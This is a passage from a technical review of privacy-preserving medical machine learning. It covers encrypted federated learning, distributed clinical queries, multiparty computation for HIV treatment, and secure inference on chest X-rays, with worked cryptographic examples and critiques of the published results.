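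Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which regulators had to judge this risk. Two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the parameters each provider shared might contain sensitive information, and that an attack, though difficult, could reconstruct the other provider's private data. The project was not extended. Because the pilot used tables of clinical values, the authority's caution seems more reasonable now than the photograph studies alone would suggest. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that a project assesses its specific risks.

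### Adding updates that the server cannot read

Hospitals can encrypt their updates before sending them to a server that might misuse them. *Homomorphic Encryption-based Privacy-preserving Federated Learning in IoT-enabled Healthcare System* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which Lin and colleagues cite as Zhang and colleagues (2022), describes a system that does this for skin lesion images by combining homomorphic encryption with random masks. The system weights participants by the quality of their data instead of the quantity, and training continues if some drop out, as long as a minimum number remain. Its stated purpose is to stop an attacker from inferring medical data from the participants' local models. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Federated Learning for the Internet of Healthcare Things* (2023), a survey, also describes the scheme as protection for private medical data. Lin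 and colleagues describe the system both as safeguarding medical data and as preventing the theft of models, and the first description fits better.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of encryption using Swedish registry data on 660,427 people, about 42,000 of whom went on to have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. The researchers held the whole dataset and divided it by county to simulate four institutions, two of which ran on the same machine as the server.

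Each round of encrypted training has five steps:

1. Each site trains the current model on its own records and computes how far every parameter has moved.
2. The site encrypts these changes with a public key shared by all sites.
3. The server adds the encrypted changes and multiplies the sum by one over the number of sites, which gives an encrypted average.
4. The server sends the encrypted average back.
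5. Each site decrypts it with the private key and starts the next round from the new model.

The encryption scheme, CKKS, works on decimal numbers and introduces only tiny rounding errors. Sharma and colleagues compared federated training under CKKS with unprotected federated training, with differential privacy, and with ordinary training on the pooled data. They tested a logistic regression with 11 parameters and a small neural network with 66, and ran every federated version for 250 rounds.

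| Training | AUROC, neural network | AUROC, logistic regression | Time, neural network | Time, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.672 | 0.670 | 7 s | 2.5 s |
| Federated, unprotected | 0.680 | 0.663 | 10 h 29 min | 19 min 41 s |
| Federated with differential privacy | 0.657 | 0.623 | 17 h 25 min | 19 min 14 s |
| Federated with homomorphic encryption | 0.686 | 0.664 | 17 h 42 min | 18 min 37 s |

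Encryption barely changed accuracy. Differential privacy harmed the predictions more than the AUROC shows. At the threshold used, the unprotected neural network flagged about 18 of every 100 people who went on to have an event, while the version with differential privacy flagged 8. For logistic regression, the number fell from 20 to 2.

The noise that reduced accuracy also gave weak protection. For logistic regression, Sharma and colleagues set epsilon to 10,000, at which differential privacy places no meaningful limit on what someone can infer. For the neural network they set it to 1, but the sites added new noise in every round. If the 1 refers to a single round, the worst-case total over 250 rounds is 250. The experiment therefore shows that their noise reduced accuracy, but not how much accuracy would fall under a strong guarantee.

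Encryption can't account for most of the extra seven hours that the encrypted neural network took to train. Encrypting and decrypting an update took 0.02 seconds in total, or about 5 seconds per site over the whole training. The version with differential privacy, which encrypted no updates, took almost as long to train as the encrypted one. Differences between runs on the rented machines seem a likelier explanation. No patient waits for training to finish, so a delay of this size matters much less than it would during prediction.

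Traffic grew far more. The neural network's 66 parameters would take about 264 bytes as ordinary 32-bit numbers, but the encrypted update was about 5.4 megabytes. Over 250 rounds, each site sent 1.35 gigabytes, which a hospital can manage. Sharma and colleagues give 1.8 kilobytes for the encrypted logistic regression. This looks like an error, because by the formula in *MedHE*, a single encrypted block with their settings takes roughly a quarter of a megabyte, however few numbers it contains.

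Encrypted updates are harder to share when the model is large. Yesmin calculates that an update for a language model with about 67 million parameters takes 255 megabytes per hospital unencrypted and over 6 gigabytes with plain CKKS encryption. *MedHE* is meant to reduce this to about 6 megabytes by sending only the largest tenth of the changes and packing 64 of them into each encrypted slot. This saving is hard to believe because Yesmin gives each slot 17 bits of precision, far too few to keep 64 numbers separate.

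In *Federated Security for Privacy Preservation of Healthcare Data in Edge-Cloud Environments*, Jayaweera, Agrawal and Karie (2025) use stronger encryption for layers they consider sensitive and lighter encryption for small ones. With ten participants, encryption took 56.5% less time than when every layer used the strongest setting. Part of the saving therefore comes from weaker security for some layers.

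### What the other hospitals can still see

In the systems of Sharma and colleagues and of Jayaweera and colleagues, every site holds the same private key. The server can't read an update, but another hospital that obtains it can, so a server operator who colludes with a single hospital can read every update. *A Survey of Machine and Deep Learning Methods for Privacy Protection* makes this objection to an earlier system with a shared key, and adds that the key is no longer safe once a participant leaves. Karatas, Ertug and colleagues (2026), who combine homomorphic encryption with differential privacy in *Federated Learning Architecture*, also warn against using one key for everyone and suggest distributing its management. Secure aggregation with pairwise masks and multiparty homomorphic encryption both avoid a shared private key.

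Even if the encryption keys are perfectly secure, the hospitals receive the average in every round and can subtract their own contributions, as in the three-hospital case count. The Swedish heart failure pilot had only two providers, so each could have recovered the other's update this way despite any encryption. With 20 sites, the subtraction leaves a blend of 19 updates, which is much harder to invert. But the blend changes from round to round as sites join, leave or lose their connection, and comparing rounds might help isolate a small site's update.

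Large batches and small models offer some protection without cryptography. In the Swedish cardiovascular study, the Uppsala site trained on about 60,000 people and sent 66 numbers per round. Those numbers can't contain the ten values recorded for each person, so reconstructing everyone's records is impossible, even though the network begins with a fully connected layer. They might still reveal something about the site's population, such as how common diabetes is. A small clinic training a large network sends many numbers computed from few patients, so encrypting the updates helps much more there.

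None of this hides the model from the participating hospitals, because each one needs the decrypted parameters to continue training. That suited EXAM, but competitors who want to charge for predictions cannot use ordinary federated learning. They need a system that keeps the model encrypted during training, such as the one described in a later section.

This openness benefits a new patient only if the hospital can run its own copy of EXAM. A small clinic that can't would have to send the patient's X-ray and blood values to a hospital or company that can, and that organisation would see them in full.

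## Asking other hospitals' records about one patient

A doctor with an unusual patient may find that nobody has trained a suitable model and that the local hospital has seen too few similar patients to draw conclusions. Other hospitals may each have seen a few. A system by George Mathew and Zoran Obradovic, computer scientists at Temple University, collects counts from those hospitals and builds a prediction rule from them, but the hospitals can read the query. A later system for comparing HIV treatments also hides the query, but can take almost 24 minutes to answer.

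### A decision tree built for one query

*A privacy-preserving framework for distributed clinical decision support* (2011) introduced the counting system and tested it on 8 and 16 sites. The system produces a decision tree, a chain of questions such as "does the patient smoke?" that ends in a prediction. A companion paper, *Constraint graphs as security filters for privacy assurance in medical transactions* (2011), models medical transactions as exchanges of graphs and adds filters for information a site does not want to disclose. In the later experiments, each patient's record is a graph whose labelled points are symptoms, and the query selects records that meet a condition, such as "Native American and aged 21 to 40".

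Mathew and Obradovic (2013), in *Dynamic distributed predictive learning models that preserve privacy*, set out the procedure:

1. The doctor sends the query to a central agent, the clearing house, which forwards it to hospitals of its choice.
2. Each hospital finds its own matching patients and tells the clearing house which attributes it has for them.
3. The clearing house draws up a common format. For every attribute, each hospital counts how many matching patients have each value, with and without the diagnosis in question, and returns the counts.
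4. The clearing house adds up the counts and splits the patients on the attribute that best separates those with the diagnosis from those without.
5. It adds each possible answer to the query, for example "and smokes" or "and does not smoke", and sends out the longer queries. The process repeats until every branch ends in a prediction.
6. The doctor receives the finished tree and runs the patient's values through it.

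Suppose the query selects people aged 55 to 65 with a lung nodule, and North, South and East each find eight. Each cell in this table gives the number of malignant nodules, followed by the number of benign ones.

| Attribute value | North | South | East | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 9, 3 |
| Non-smoker | 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 9 |
| Weight loss | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
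| No weight loss | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | 8, 10 |

The clearing house scores each attribute by its impurity, which is 0 if every group contains only one kind of nodule and 1 if every group is half and half:

impurity = −(1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ · log₂(vᵢⱼ / Σₖ vᵢₖ).

Here vᵢⱼ is the total number of patients with value i and outcome j, and N is the number of patients. Smokers and non-smokers both divide three to one by outcome, so smoking scores 0.81. Weight loss scores (6 × 0.92 + 18 × 0.99) / 24 = 0.97. Smoking has the lower score, so the tree splits on it. Using only its own eight patients, North would have chosen weight loss, which scores 0.45 on them, compared with 1 for smoking.

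The formula uses only the totals, so the method builds the same tree as a program that has all the records in one place, except where two attributes tie.

### Tests on American hospital stays

Mathew and Obradovic tested the system mainly on the Nationwide Inpatient Sample, which covers about eight million US hospital stays a year. They gave each hospital its own database in a simulation, so no real hospital answered a query. Each record held age, race, sex and 259 yes-or-no diagnosis codes, and the tree predicted one of the codes from the rest of the record.

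In *A distributed decision support algorithm that preserves personal privacy*, Mathew and Obradovic (2014) tested a distributed method for identifying high blood pressure among Californian teenagers in 83 hospitals. It classified 22,628 of 23,508 records correctly, one fewer than an ordinary program using the pooled records. The paper reports an accuracy of 84.09%, but these counts give 96.3%. High blood pressure is uncommon in teenagers, so a decision tree that always predicted "no" might do almost as well, which makes the test better evidence that the two methods agree than that either is useful.

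In 2012, Mathew and Obradovic's *Distributed Privacy Preserving Decision System for Predicting Hospitalization Risk* tested decision trees for identifying patients with diabetes at nine hospitals with fewer than 100 relevant records each. Trees built at single hospitals classified 198 of 373 patients correctly (53%), counting as errors the 16 patients whom three hospitals could not classify. The joint tree got 235 right (63%), and pooling the records gave 64%. Some of the gain probably comes from how Mathew and Obradovic chose the hospitals, since they took small ones whose own trees had failed or scored below 60%. The gain shrank to 0.37 percentage points when they added larger hospitals, with up to 1,000 records each.

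Rare diagnoses need a different approach, because a tree can score well by almost always predicting "no". In *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Decision Support System for Highly Imbalanced Clinical Data*, Mathew and Obradovic (2013) built several trees and combined their votes. Each tree used all the patients with the diagnosis and three times as many without it.

| Query | Diagnosis | Patients with it | Cases found by one ordinary tree | Cases found by voting trees |
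|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American, aged 21–40 | Gastrointestinal bleeding | 127 of 8,216 | 20% | 84% |
| Aged 40–50, in Georgia, South Carolina or Virginia | Narrowed arteries outside the heart | 1,259 of 61,531 | 11% | 60% |
| Aged 28–39, in California | Pancreatic disorders other than diabetes | 2,190 of 110,242 | 14% | 75% |

The voting trees also raised more false alarms. In the bleeding test they wrongly flagged 17% of the patients without the diagnosis, up from 2%, so only about 7 of every 100 patients they flagged had it. The most influential attribute in those trees was the code for normal pregnancy or delivery, presumably because many women of that age are in hospital to give birth. The code helps to sort completed records, but that is little evidence of how the system would do with a patient the doctor hasn't yet diagnosed.

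### What the query and the counts give away

Every hospital that receives the query can read it. "Native American and aged 21 to 40" describes many people, but a doctor with an unusual patient would want a narrower query. A hospital in the same town might recognise the patient from four or five traits, and it would also learn which diagnosis the doctor has in mind. The patient's other values stay with the doctor, because the tree is sent to the doctor. The longer queries don't reveal those values either, because the clearing house sends out every branch, not only the one that fits the patient. Lin and colleagues count this among the systems that protect patients, but it protects the earlier patients more than the new one.

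The earlier patients' privacy is also at risk, because the clearing house receives each hospital's table separately. The table from South shows that all four of its matching smokers had cancer, so anyone at the clearing house who knows that a certain smoker of that age went to South with a nodule can tell that the patient had cancer. Mathew and Obradovic assume the clearing house is trusted and encrypt messages to keep out eavesdroppers, whom they consider the main adversary. Secure aggregation could hide the separate tables from the clearing house too, because the impurity formula uses only their sum.

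Mathew and Obradovic's system for rare diagnoses excludes any hospital with fewer than four matching patients, because someone might identify a patient from small counts. But it applies this check only once, before building the trees, and the groups shrink with every split. In the Californian pancreas test the trees were 107 levels deep on average, and a branch can contain a single patient at some hospital long before that depth. The hospital then returns a table for every attribute, each with a single 1 in the row for that patient's value, and together the tables reveal the patient's whole record except for the name. To block such replies, a hospital would need to install its own filter. Both leaks are worse for unusual patients, since a narrower query reveals more about the new patient and matches fewer earlier ones.

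### Comparing HIV treatments without showing the virus

For HIV, a readable query would be unacceptable. Doctors choose drugs according to the mutations in the patient's virus, and the viral sequence is so distinctive that it almost identifies the patient. If two patients have nearly identical sequences, one has probably infected the other. Doctors may also be unwilling to show colleagues which treatments they chose and how those turned out.

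Attema, Mancini and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach to privacy-preserving clinical decision support systems*, therefore used MPC. Each record contains the virus's mutations, the treatment, and the number of days until the treatment failed, meaning that the patient switched drugs, stopped treatment or died. A string of 100 to 200 ones and zeros marks which mutations are present. Two viruses count as similar if their strings differ in fewer than B places, where B is a chosen threshold. For each treatment, the system averages the days to failure over all patients whose virus is similar to the queried patient's.

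Two servers hold the data as secret shares. The doctors who contribute records send each server one share of every record, and the doctor with a new patient splits that patient's mutation string the same way. The servers compute on the shares, and each returns its share of the result to the doctor, who adds the two shares to get the result. Spini, Mancini and colleagues (2022) suggest in the journal version, *New Approach to Privacy-Preserving Clinical Decision Support Systems for HIV Treatment*, that medical institutions or IT companies could run the servers. If the servers do not collude, each learns only the size and format of the database and the number of queries.

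This hides past decisions, because neither server can read which treatment a record contains. It also hides the decision the doctor is about to make, because one query returns the averages for 100 treatments and the doctor never has to say which one they are considering.

This secrecy makes queries slow to answer. A normal database would skip the records that don't match, but skipping them would show the servers which ones do. The servers therefore have to do the same work on every record, roughly 2,000 multiplications each. Attema and colleagues answered a query on 20,000 artificial records, about the number of people registered with HIV in the Netherlands, in under 24 minutes, using one processor core on each of two machines in a local network. The servers must also prepare random numbers for the multiplications before the query arrives, which Attema and colleagues estimate would take another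 22 minutes. If the same machines did both jobs in turn, they could answer about 31 queries a day.

That is too slow for Attema and colleagues, who want an answer before the patient leaves the office. They expect faster code, parallel computing and better machines to help. MPC can be much quicker for other tasks. *Clinical research on secure multi-party computation technology for auxiliary respiratory pathogen diagnosis* (2026) reports that a rule-based system for young children took 2.3 seconds with MPC and 0.15 seconds without encryption.

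Nobody has shown that the HIV averages would improve treatment. The experiment used a simplified measure of similarity and no real patients. The average also includes only treatments that have already failed. If a drug is still working for 90 of 100 patients and failed in the other ten after 200 days, the system reports 200 days. A clinical version would also have to count the patients whose treatment is still working.

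Small groups are a risk here as well. The formula returns an average even when only one patient matches, and that average is then the patient's own number of days. A querier who already had someone's mutation string, perhaps from a laboratory report, could search for exact matches and learn which treatments that person had received and how long they lasted. The servers could not detect this, because the query and the number of matches are hidden from them. They could enforce a minimum group size under MPC with some extra computation, but the published formula has none. Attema and colleagues leave it to later work to defend against users who extract data through many queries.

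### Speed, secrecy and the missing model owner

| | Mathew and Obradovic | Attema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Stay at the hospitals, but the clearing house sees each hospital's counts | Two servers hold shares that neither can read alone |
| Query | The clearing house and the chosen hospitals can read its conditions | Only the doctor can read it |
| Model | The clearing house and the doctor have the tree, and the longer queries show hospitals its branches | A published formula |
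| Answer | Only the doctor sees it | Only the doctor sees it |
| Time per query | Not published | Under 24 minutes, plus an estimated 22 minutes of preparation |
| Whom the doctor must trust | The clearing house and the hospitals | Two servers not to collude |

Counting readable records takes far less computation than MPC, so Mathew and Obradovic's system should be faster, though they give no running times. Messages may cause more delay than counting, because the clearing house has to wait for replies at each level of a tree before starting the next. The bleeding test used 11 trees averaging 35 levels, and the pancreas test used 25 trees averaging 107. At a tenth of a second per exchange, building the trees one after another would take about 40 seconds for the bleeding test and four and a half minutes for the pancreas test.

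Neither system has a model owner who, like the lung specialist, wants to keep a rule private. The clearing house builds a new tree from everyone's counts and gives it to whoever asked. Mathew and Obradovic also tried lending small hospitals a tree from one large hospital. It did slightly better than the joint tree, but the difference was not statistically significant. They saw no privacy problem because they believed a model contains no patient information. That is doubtful for very deep trees, where one branch may describe a single earlier patient. They also did not consider that the large hospital might want to charge for its tree.

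The HIV system uses a public formula and keeps the patient records secret. Spini and colleagues call systems that query a remote disease-prediction model "not directly comparable" with theirs because the purposes differ. A querier who asks enough questions could still copy secret data, but would get patients' treatment histories rather than the weights of a specialist's model.

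## Chest X-rays diagnosed without showing the image or the model

A company has trained a neural network to read chest X-rays, and a hospital wants to use it on one patient. If the hospital uploads the X-ray, the company sees the patient's data. If the company sends the network to the hospital, it gives away its product. *PrivDNN* (2026) describes this dilemma and a third option, in which both sides send what they have to a trusted third party, who then sees both the X-ray and the network. Secure inference gives the hospital its answer without any of these disclosures. Two research groups tried it on chest X-rays in 2021, four years before Lin and colleagues argued that nobody had adequately protected both sides.

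### One secret weight times one secret feature

A neural network mostly computes weighted sums. It multiplies each input, or feature, by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total to the next layer. At the start, the hospital knows the features and the company knows the weights. In later layers, the features are intermediate results that neither side should see, because they depend on both the patient and the model. The two sides therefore keep every number as a pair of secret shares.

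Two parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, as with the three hospitals' case counts, but they need to exchange messages to multiply them. Suppose the hospital holds h₁ and h₂, the company holds k₁ and k₂, the feature is h₁ + k₁ and the weight is h₂ + k₂. The product of the feature and the weight contains h₁k₂ and k₁h₂, which neither side can compute alone.

*ARIANN* (Ryffel et al., 2020) solves this with a standard device, the Beaver triple. Before the query arrives, a third party draws two random numbers, a and b, multiplies them to get c, and gives each side one share of each number. Say the feature x is 7, the weight w is 6, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of each result. The third party draws 31 and 58, whose product is 1,798, so c is 98.

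| | Hospital | Company | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature x | 52 | 55 | 7 |
| Weight w | 83 | 23 | 6 |
| Random a | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| Random b | 90 | 68 | 58 |
| c = a × b | 45 | 53 | 98 |
| d = x − a, announced | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| e = w − b, announced | 93 | 55 | 48 |
| Share of the product | 9 | 33 | 42 |

Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of x and announces the result, which gives d. They do the same with w and b to get e. Since x = a + d and w = b + e,

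x · w = c + d · b + e · a + d · e.

Both sides now know d and e and hold shares of a, b and c, so each can compute its share of the product on its own. The hospital computes 45 + 76 × 90 + 48 × 12 + 76 × 48 = 11,109 and keeps the last two digits, 09. The company computes 53 + 76 × 68 + 48 × 19 = 6,133 and keeps 33. It leaves out d · e because only one side may add that term. The two shares add up to 42, which is 7 × 6.

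Like a single share, the announced 76 reveals nothing about the feature, as long as a is used only once. If the two sides used the same a for a second feature, the difference between the two announcements would be the difference between the features. A network therefore uses up a large supply of random numbers. It doesn't need a separate exchange for each product, though, because in a real system a, b and c are tables of numbers, and one exchange covers all the products in a layer.

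Real weights have decimals. The two sides turn 0.350 into 350 before they start, and trim the surplus digits after each multiplication.

### Why a comparison costs more than a sum

Between the weighted sums, most image networks apply a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. This takes an ordinary computer almost no work, but it is one of the most difficult steps to carry out on secret shares.

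On the two-digit dial, 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers, so −3 becomes 97. Shares of 42 and 55 add up to 97, which is negative. Shares of 42 and 65 add up to 107, which is 7 on the dial and positive. The hospital holds 42 in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. The sign depends on how the digits carry when the shares are added, and computing that takes more than a few sums and products. Neither side may learn the result, since a list of which units output zero would reveal something about the image.

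Ryffel and colleagues give most of this work to the third party. It draws a random mask α and turns the test of whether a number is at most α into two keys, one for each side. The two sides announce their shares of the secret number plus α, so both see only the masked total. Each side then applies its key to the 32 binary digits of that total and gets a share of 1 if the secret number was zero or negative, or a share of 0 if it was positive. In a second exchange, the two sides use this result to keep the number or set it to zero. A sum needs no exchanges, and a ReLU needs two, compared with ten in the earlier system FALCON.

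Each side needs about 800 bytes of key to test one four-byte number, according to the formula of Ryffel and colleagues. ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers, applies ReLU about 2.3 million times to an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each side needs nearly two gigabytes of fresh keys per image.

The method also makes occasional mistakes, because the masked number can exceed the allowed range and change sign. For one larger network on small photographs, Ryffel and colleagues reported one error per 100 million comparisons, and each image needed about a million comparisons. Rounding probably affects accuracy more. On a set of test photographs, ResNet18 classified 95.3% correctly in its normal form and 94.7% on secret shares, a difference of one picture, but the rounded version without secrecy also scored 94.7%.

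### PriMIA: three hospitals and a remote doctor

In *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging* (2021), Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues combined secure inference with federated learning in PriMIA, a free program for medical images. In their case study, three hospitals train a ResNet18 with 11.1 million parameters to classify children's chest X-rays, and a doctor elsewhere then uses the model without seeing it.

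The hospitals combine their updates by secure aggregation. Kaissis and colleagues report that the resulting model performed about as well as models trained locally without protection. PriMIA can also add noise for differential privacy. Here epsilon was 6, a loose limit that allows a result to become about 400 times more likely because one child's X-ray was in the training data. In the earlier insurance example, this limit would cap the rise in inferred risk at 4 percentage points. The heart condition itself adds only 2, so the guarantee would not protect that patient.

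Few attackers come close to the worst case that epsilon describes, so testing an actual attack is also useful. Kaissis and colleagues used gradient inversion and found that PriMIA's protections prevented it from reconstructing usable images. The size of the updates would not have stopped the attack, because an update with 11.1 million numbers has room for more than 200 X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, at about 50,000 values each. The updates in the Swedish heart study were tiny by comparison. Still, one failed attack is weaker evidence than a tight guarantee. An attacker with an image generator trained on similar X-rays might do better, a possibility that Valadi and colleagues also left open.

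After training, all three hospitals have the model and can read its parameters, but the remote doctor never gets it. The doctor's computer splits the X-ray into shares, the model owner splits the parameters, and a separate provider supplies the random numbers. The two computers work through the network layer by layer as described above, and the doctor then receives both shares of the answer. The size of the image and the layout of the network are public, as is usual in such systems, so the doctor may know that the model is a ResNet18 but not know its parameters.

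PriMIA adapts the *ARIANN* protocol, whose published timings show roughly how long the doctor would wait. Ryffel and colleagues ran a ResNet18 on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the random numbers and keys | 10.0 s |
| Prediction on a local network, ordinary processors | 19.9 s |
| Prediction on a local network, graphics processors | 13.9 s |
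| Prediction with a 70-millisecond network delay | 24.1 s |
| Traffic during the prediction | 148 MB |

Images were processed in batches where memory allowed, so these may not be times for a single image, but another result suggests that they are. Running the whole test set took 0.95 hours. One mistake changed the accuracy by about 0.6 points, so the set must have held around 150 images, which gives a little over 20 seconds each. The prediction times start after the keys are in place, and the 148 megabytes don't include the keys. A provider could shorten the doctor's wait by preparing the keys overnight, but it would still have to deliver gigabytes for every X-ray.

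### The same test without a third party

In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021), Soin, Bhatu and colleagues used CrypTFlow2 to avoid needing a provider of random numbers. This Microsoft Research tool converts an ordinary neural network into a protocol between two parties.

Two parties can make their own shares of a product with homomorphic encryption. *OptiPrime* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. In the small example, the hospital encrypts the feature 7 and sends it to the company. The company multiplies the encrypted number by its weight of 6, subtracts a random number, say 30, and sends back the result. The hospital decrypts it to get 12 and the company keeps 30, so they hold shares of 42. The two parties compute the weighted sums in each layer this way and use multi-party computation for the comparisons.

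Soin and colleagues used a DenseNet-121, a network with 121 layers and 7 million parameters. It was a strong entry in CheXpert, a public competition for reading chest X-rays. They ran it with and without CrypTFlow2 on 1,149 images that radiologists had labelled. Of these, 668 came from the competition's American test set and 481 from three hospitals and three outpatient centres in India.

| Finding | US, ordinary | US, encrypted | India, ordinary | India, encrypted |
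|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fluid in the lung (oedema) | 0.89 | 0.89 | – | – |
| Collapsed lung tissue | – | – | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Nothing found | 0.90 | 0.90 | – | – |

The numbers are AUROCs, and none of the differences is significant. Still, the rise from 0.88 to 0.90 for an enlarged heart is odd, because encryption changes only the rounding and cannot improve a diagnosis. For the same finding, the average error of the predicted probabilities was identical to three decimals in both versions, so one of the tables may contain a mistake. Soin and colleagues also tested whether the encrypted and ordinary outputs had the same overall distribution. They could not reject this for any finding, but the test would miss changes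 that cancel out between patients. The largest change in any one patient's probability would have been more informative.

For each image, the encrypted version took 15 minutes and sent 60 gigabytes between the two machines. The unencrypted version took 0.3 seconds, and the X-ray file is 0.3 megabytes. Both machines were ordinary rented ones with four processor cores each, but the connection between them was very fast, at 3 gigabits per second.

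Most of this time seems to come from doing without a third party. Kumar, Rathee and colleagues (2019), in *CRYPTFLOW*, the forerunner of CrypTFlow2, ran a DenseNet-121 among three parties in about 30 seconds. Their images had about half as many pixels, and the machines differed, so a fair guess is that the third party makes prediction about 15 times faster.

Soin and colleagues think the third party isn't worth including, arguing that it weakens security and adds legal work because the hospital and the company must both reach an agreement with another organisation. They also criticise PriMIA for being hard to reproduce and unable to run large models. The second criticism needs qualifying, because PriMIA's network has more parameters than theirs, although theirs is much deeper. The number of comparisons depends more on the layers and the image size than on the parameters. Several of these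 critics work at Microsoft Research, where CrypTFlow2 comes from.

### Testing a model before buying it

Taking fifteen minutes to diagnose an X-ray would be hard to accept in an emergency department, but Soin and colleagues have in mind a hospital that wants to try a commercial model on its own patients before paying for it.

At present, either the hospital sends anonymised X-rays to the company, which requires contracts and ethics approval, or the company installs its model at the hospital, after encrypting the files and locking down the software to prevent copying. Soin and colleagues say that the agreements alone can take weeks or months, and a hospital comparing several products has to repeat the process with each company. The slow prediction matters little by comparison. Their own 1,149 images would take 12 days if a pair of machines processed them one after another, and much less if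 the hospital rented more machines. The traffic would be about 69 terabytes either way.

Secure inference also gives hospitals a better way to test a company's model. The company never sees the test images, so it can't tune its model to them, and the hospital can reuse them to test the next company's model. In ordinary competitions, organisers often protect their test images by having contestants hand over their models.

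The argument is sound on computing time, but its legal side is a forecast. Soin and colleagues did not measure how long a hospital's lawyers would take to approve an encrypted test, and they leave the comparison of costs to others. The Munich and Rome project used multi-party computation and still needed more than a year of preparation. Its lawyers also advised treating the shared data as pseudonymised, which means data protection law still applies. A regulator may therefore require contracts even when the X-rays are encrypted. Encryption could still save a lot of time once one hospital's approval serves as a template for the next.

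The protocol also doesn't show that the company tested the weights it intends to sell. The hospital knows the layout of the network, because both sides' programs are built from it, but the weights are the company's secret input. The company could test a better version than the one it delivers, or update the model a month later. The hospital would need a way to confirm that the tested and delivered weights match, such as a cryptographic fingerprint that the company publishes beforehand and the protocol checks.

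### What is left of the one-sidedness claim

| | PriMIA | CrypTFlow2 study |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Stay at the three hospitals, which share only combined updates | Outside the study |
| Query | Only the remote doctor sees it | Only the hospital sees it |
| Model | The three training hospitals can read it, the remote doctor can't | Only the company can read the weights |
| Answer | Only the remote doctor sees it | Only the hospital sees it |
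| Time per image | About 20 seconds for the same type of network in *ARIANN*, after preparation | 15 minutes |
| Who must behave | Both sides, and the provider of random numbers | Both sides |

Both systems hide the query from the model's owner and the model from whoever sends the query, during the same prediction. This refutes the broad version of Lin and colleagues' claim, that every earlier system left one side exposed. They list PriMIA among the systems that protect only doctors, but they describe only how it trains a model. PriMIA's abstract states that predictions are encrypted "to prevent the disclosure of the data and the model".

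PriMIA is also evidence that a system for one side can be usefully joined to a system for the other. It trains a ResNet18 with one set of tools and answers queries on the same model with another.

The claim is partly correct. Secure inference stops the attribute attack by the model owner or the platform, because neither can read the patient's age, weight or X-ray. It doesn't stop a querier from using the model's answers to copy it, which a later section covers. If "adequate" protection has to include a quick reply, 15 minutes is too slow, though 20 seconds may be fast enough.

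The table's entries on the query and the model hold only if the parties are honest but curious. In PriMIA, they also hold only if the provider of the random numbers keeps those numbers secret. In the worked example, the provider knows that a is 31. If it tells the company, the company can add the announced 76 to get 107, which reveals that the hospital's feature is 7. The company could recover every pixel in the same way.

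A company that cheats during the protocol is harder to guard against. Kumar and colleagues used processors that can prove which program they are running, which raised the time for large image networks from about 30 seconds to just under two minutes. *CryptDough* (Faisal, Lanz and colleagues, 2026) used cryptography alone to classify 64 chest X-rays and link the results to secret health records and oxygen measurements. With honest-but-curious parties, this took about a minute on a local network and under five minutes on a slower connection. Protection against cheating raised the time on the slower connection to 18 minutes if most parties were assumed to be honest, and to just over an hour without that assumption. A hospital and a company working alone would need this stronger protection. The published time, about a minute per X-ray, excludes preparation. Even this protection can't detect a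 company that enters the wrong weights at the start.

### Faster systems since 2021

Encrypted image reading began with very small networks. *PRICE* (2026) reports that CryptoNets, one of the first systems to run a neural network entirely on encrypted inputs, took about 250 seconds per image. A later system with a 20-layer network took 2,271 seconds to process a small photograph on a single processor thread. More recently, Neu-Jeans reduced the time for encrypted prediction on full-sized photographs to a few seconds, using only homomorphic encryption.

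Yu and colleagues have the fastest comparable result for running a complete network between two parties without a helper. In September 2026 they reported 2.9 seconds for a ResNet18 and 14.6 seconds for the larger ResNet50. They used photographs, but an X-ray of the same size would take as long, because the two sides perform the same operations whatever the image shows. Rounding lowered the ResNet50's accuracy by 0.2 points. The times depend on a special accelerator chip in the company's server. They also simulated two connection speeds and didn't say which one these times belong to.

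When Yu and colleagues added the chip to an earlier protocol, prediction became only 1.37 times faster, because the machines spent most of their time sending encrypted numbers to each other. Each encrypted message had room for 8,192 numbers, but much of that space held unneeded by-products. The researchers removed these by-products by adding to each message a copy in which every second number had the opposite sign, so that those numbers cancelled and the others doubled. After a few more rounds, only useful results were left, and the company could pack the results of many messages into one. This reduced the number of encrypted replies by a factor of up to 128.

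Hospitals with many images to process can work faster still if they accept a third server. Faisal and colleagues ran VGG16, an older and heavier network, on 192 full-sized photographs in 51 seconds, or about 0.27 seconds each. They processed the photographs as a batch on very powerful machines. A doctor with one X-ray would wait longer than 0.27 seconds, because a single image needs all the messages that the images in a batch share.

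The fastest diagnosis of an actual chest X-ray comes from *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which avoids encrypting most of the network. Many medical image models are built on a general-purpose network that anyone can download. In *Gecko*, the hospital runs this public part on its own computer, which turns the X-ray into 88,000 numbers. The hospital encrypts these numbers and sends them to the company, whose secret part of the model is a single layer of weighted sums, one for pneumonia and one for its absence. The company's computer calculates these sums without decrypting anything, much as the specialist's did with the two-item lung score, and makes no comparisons under encryption.

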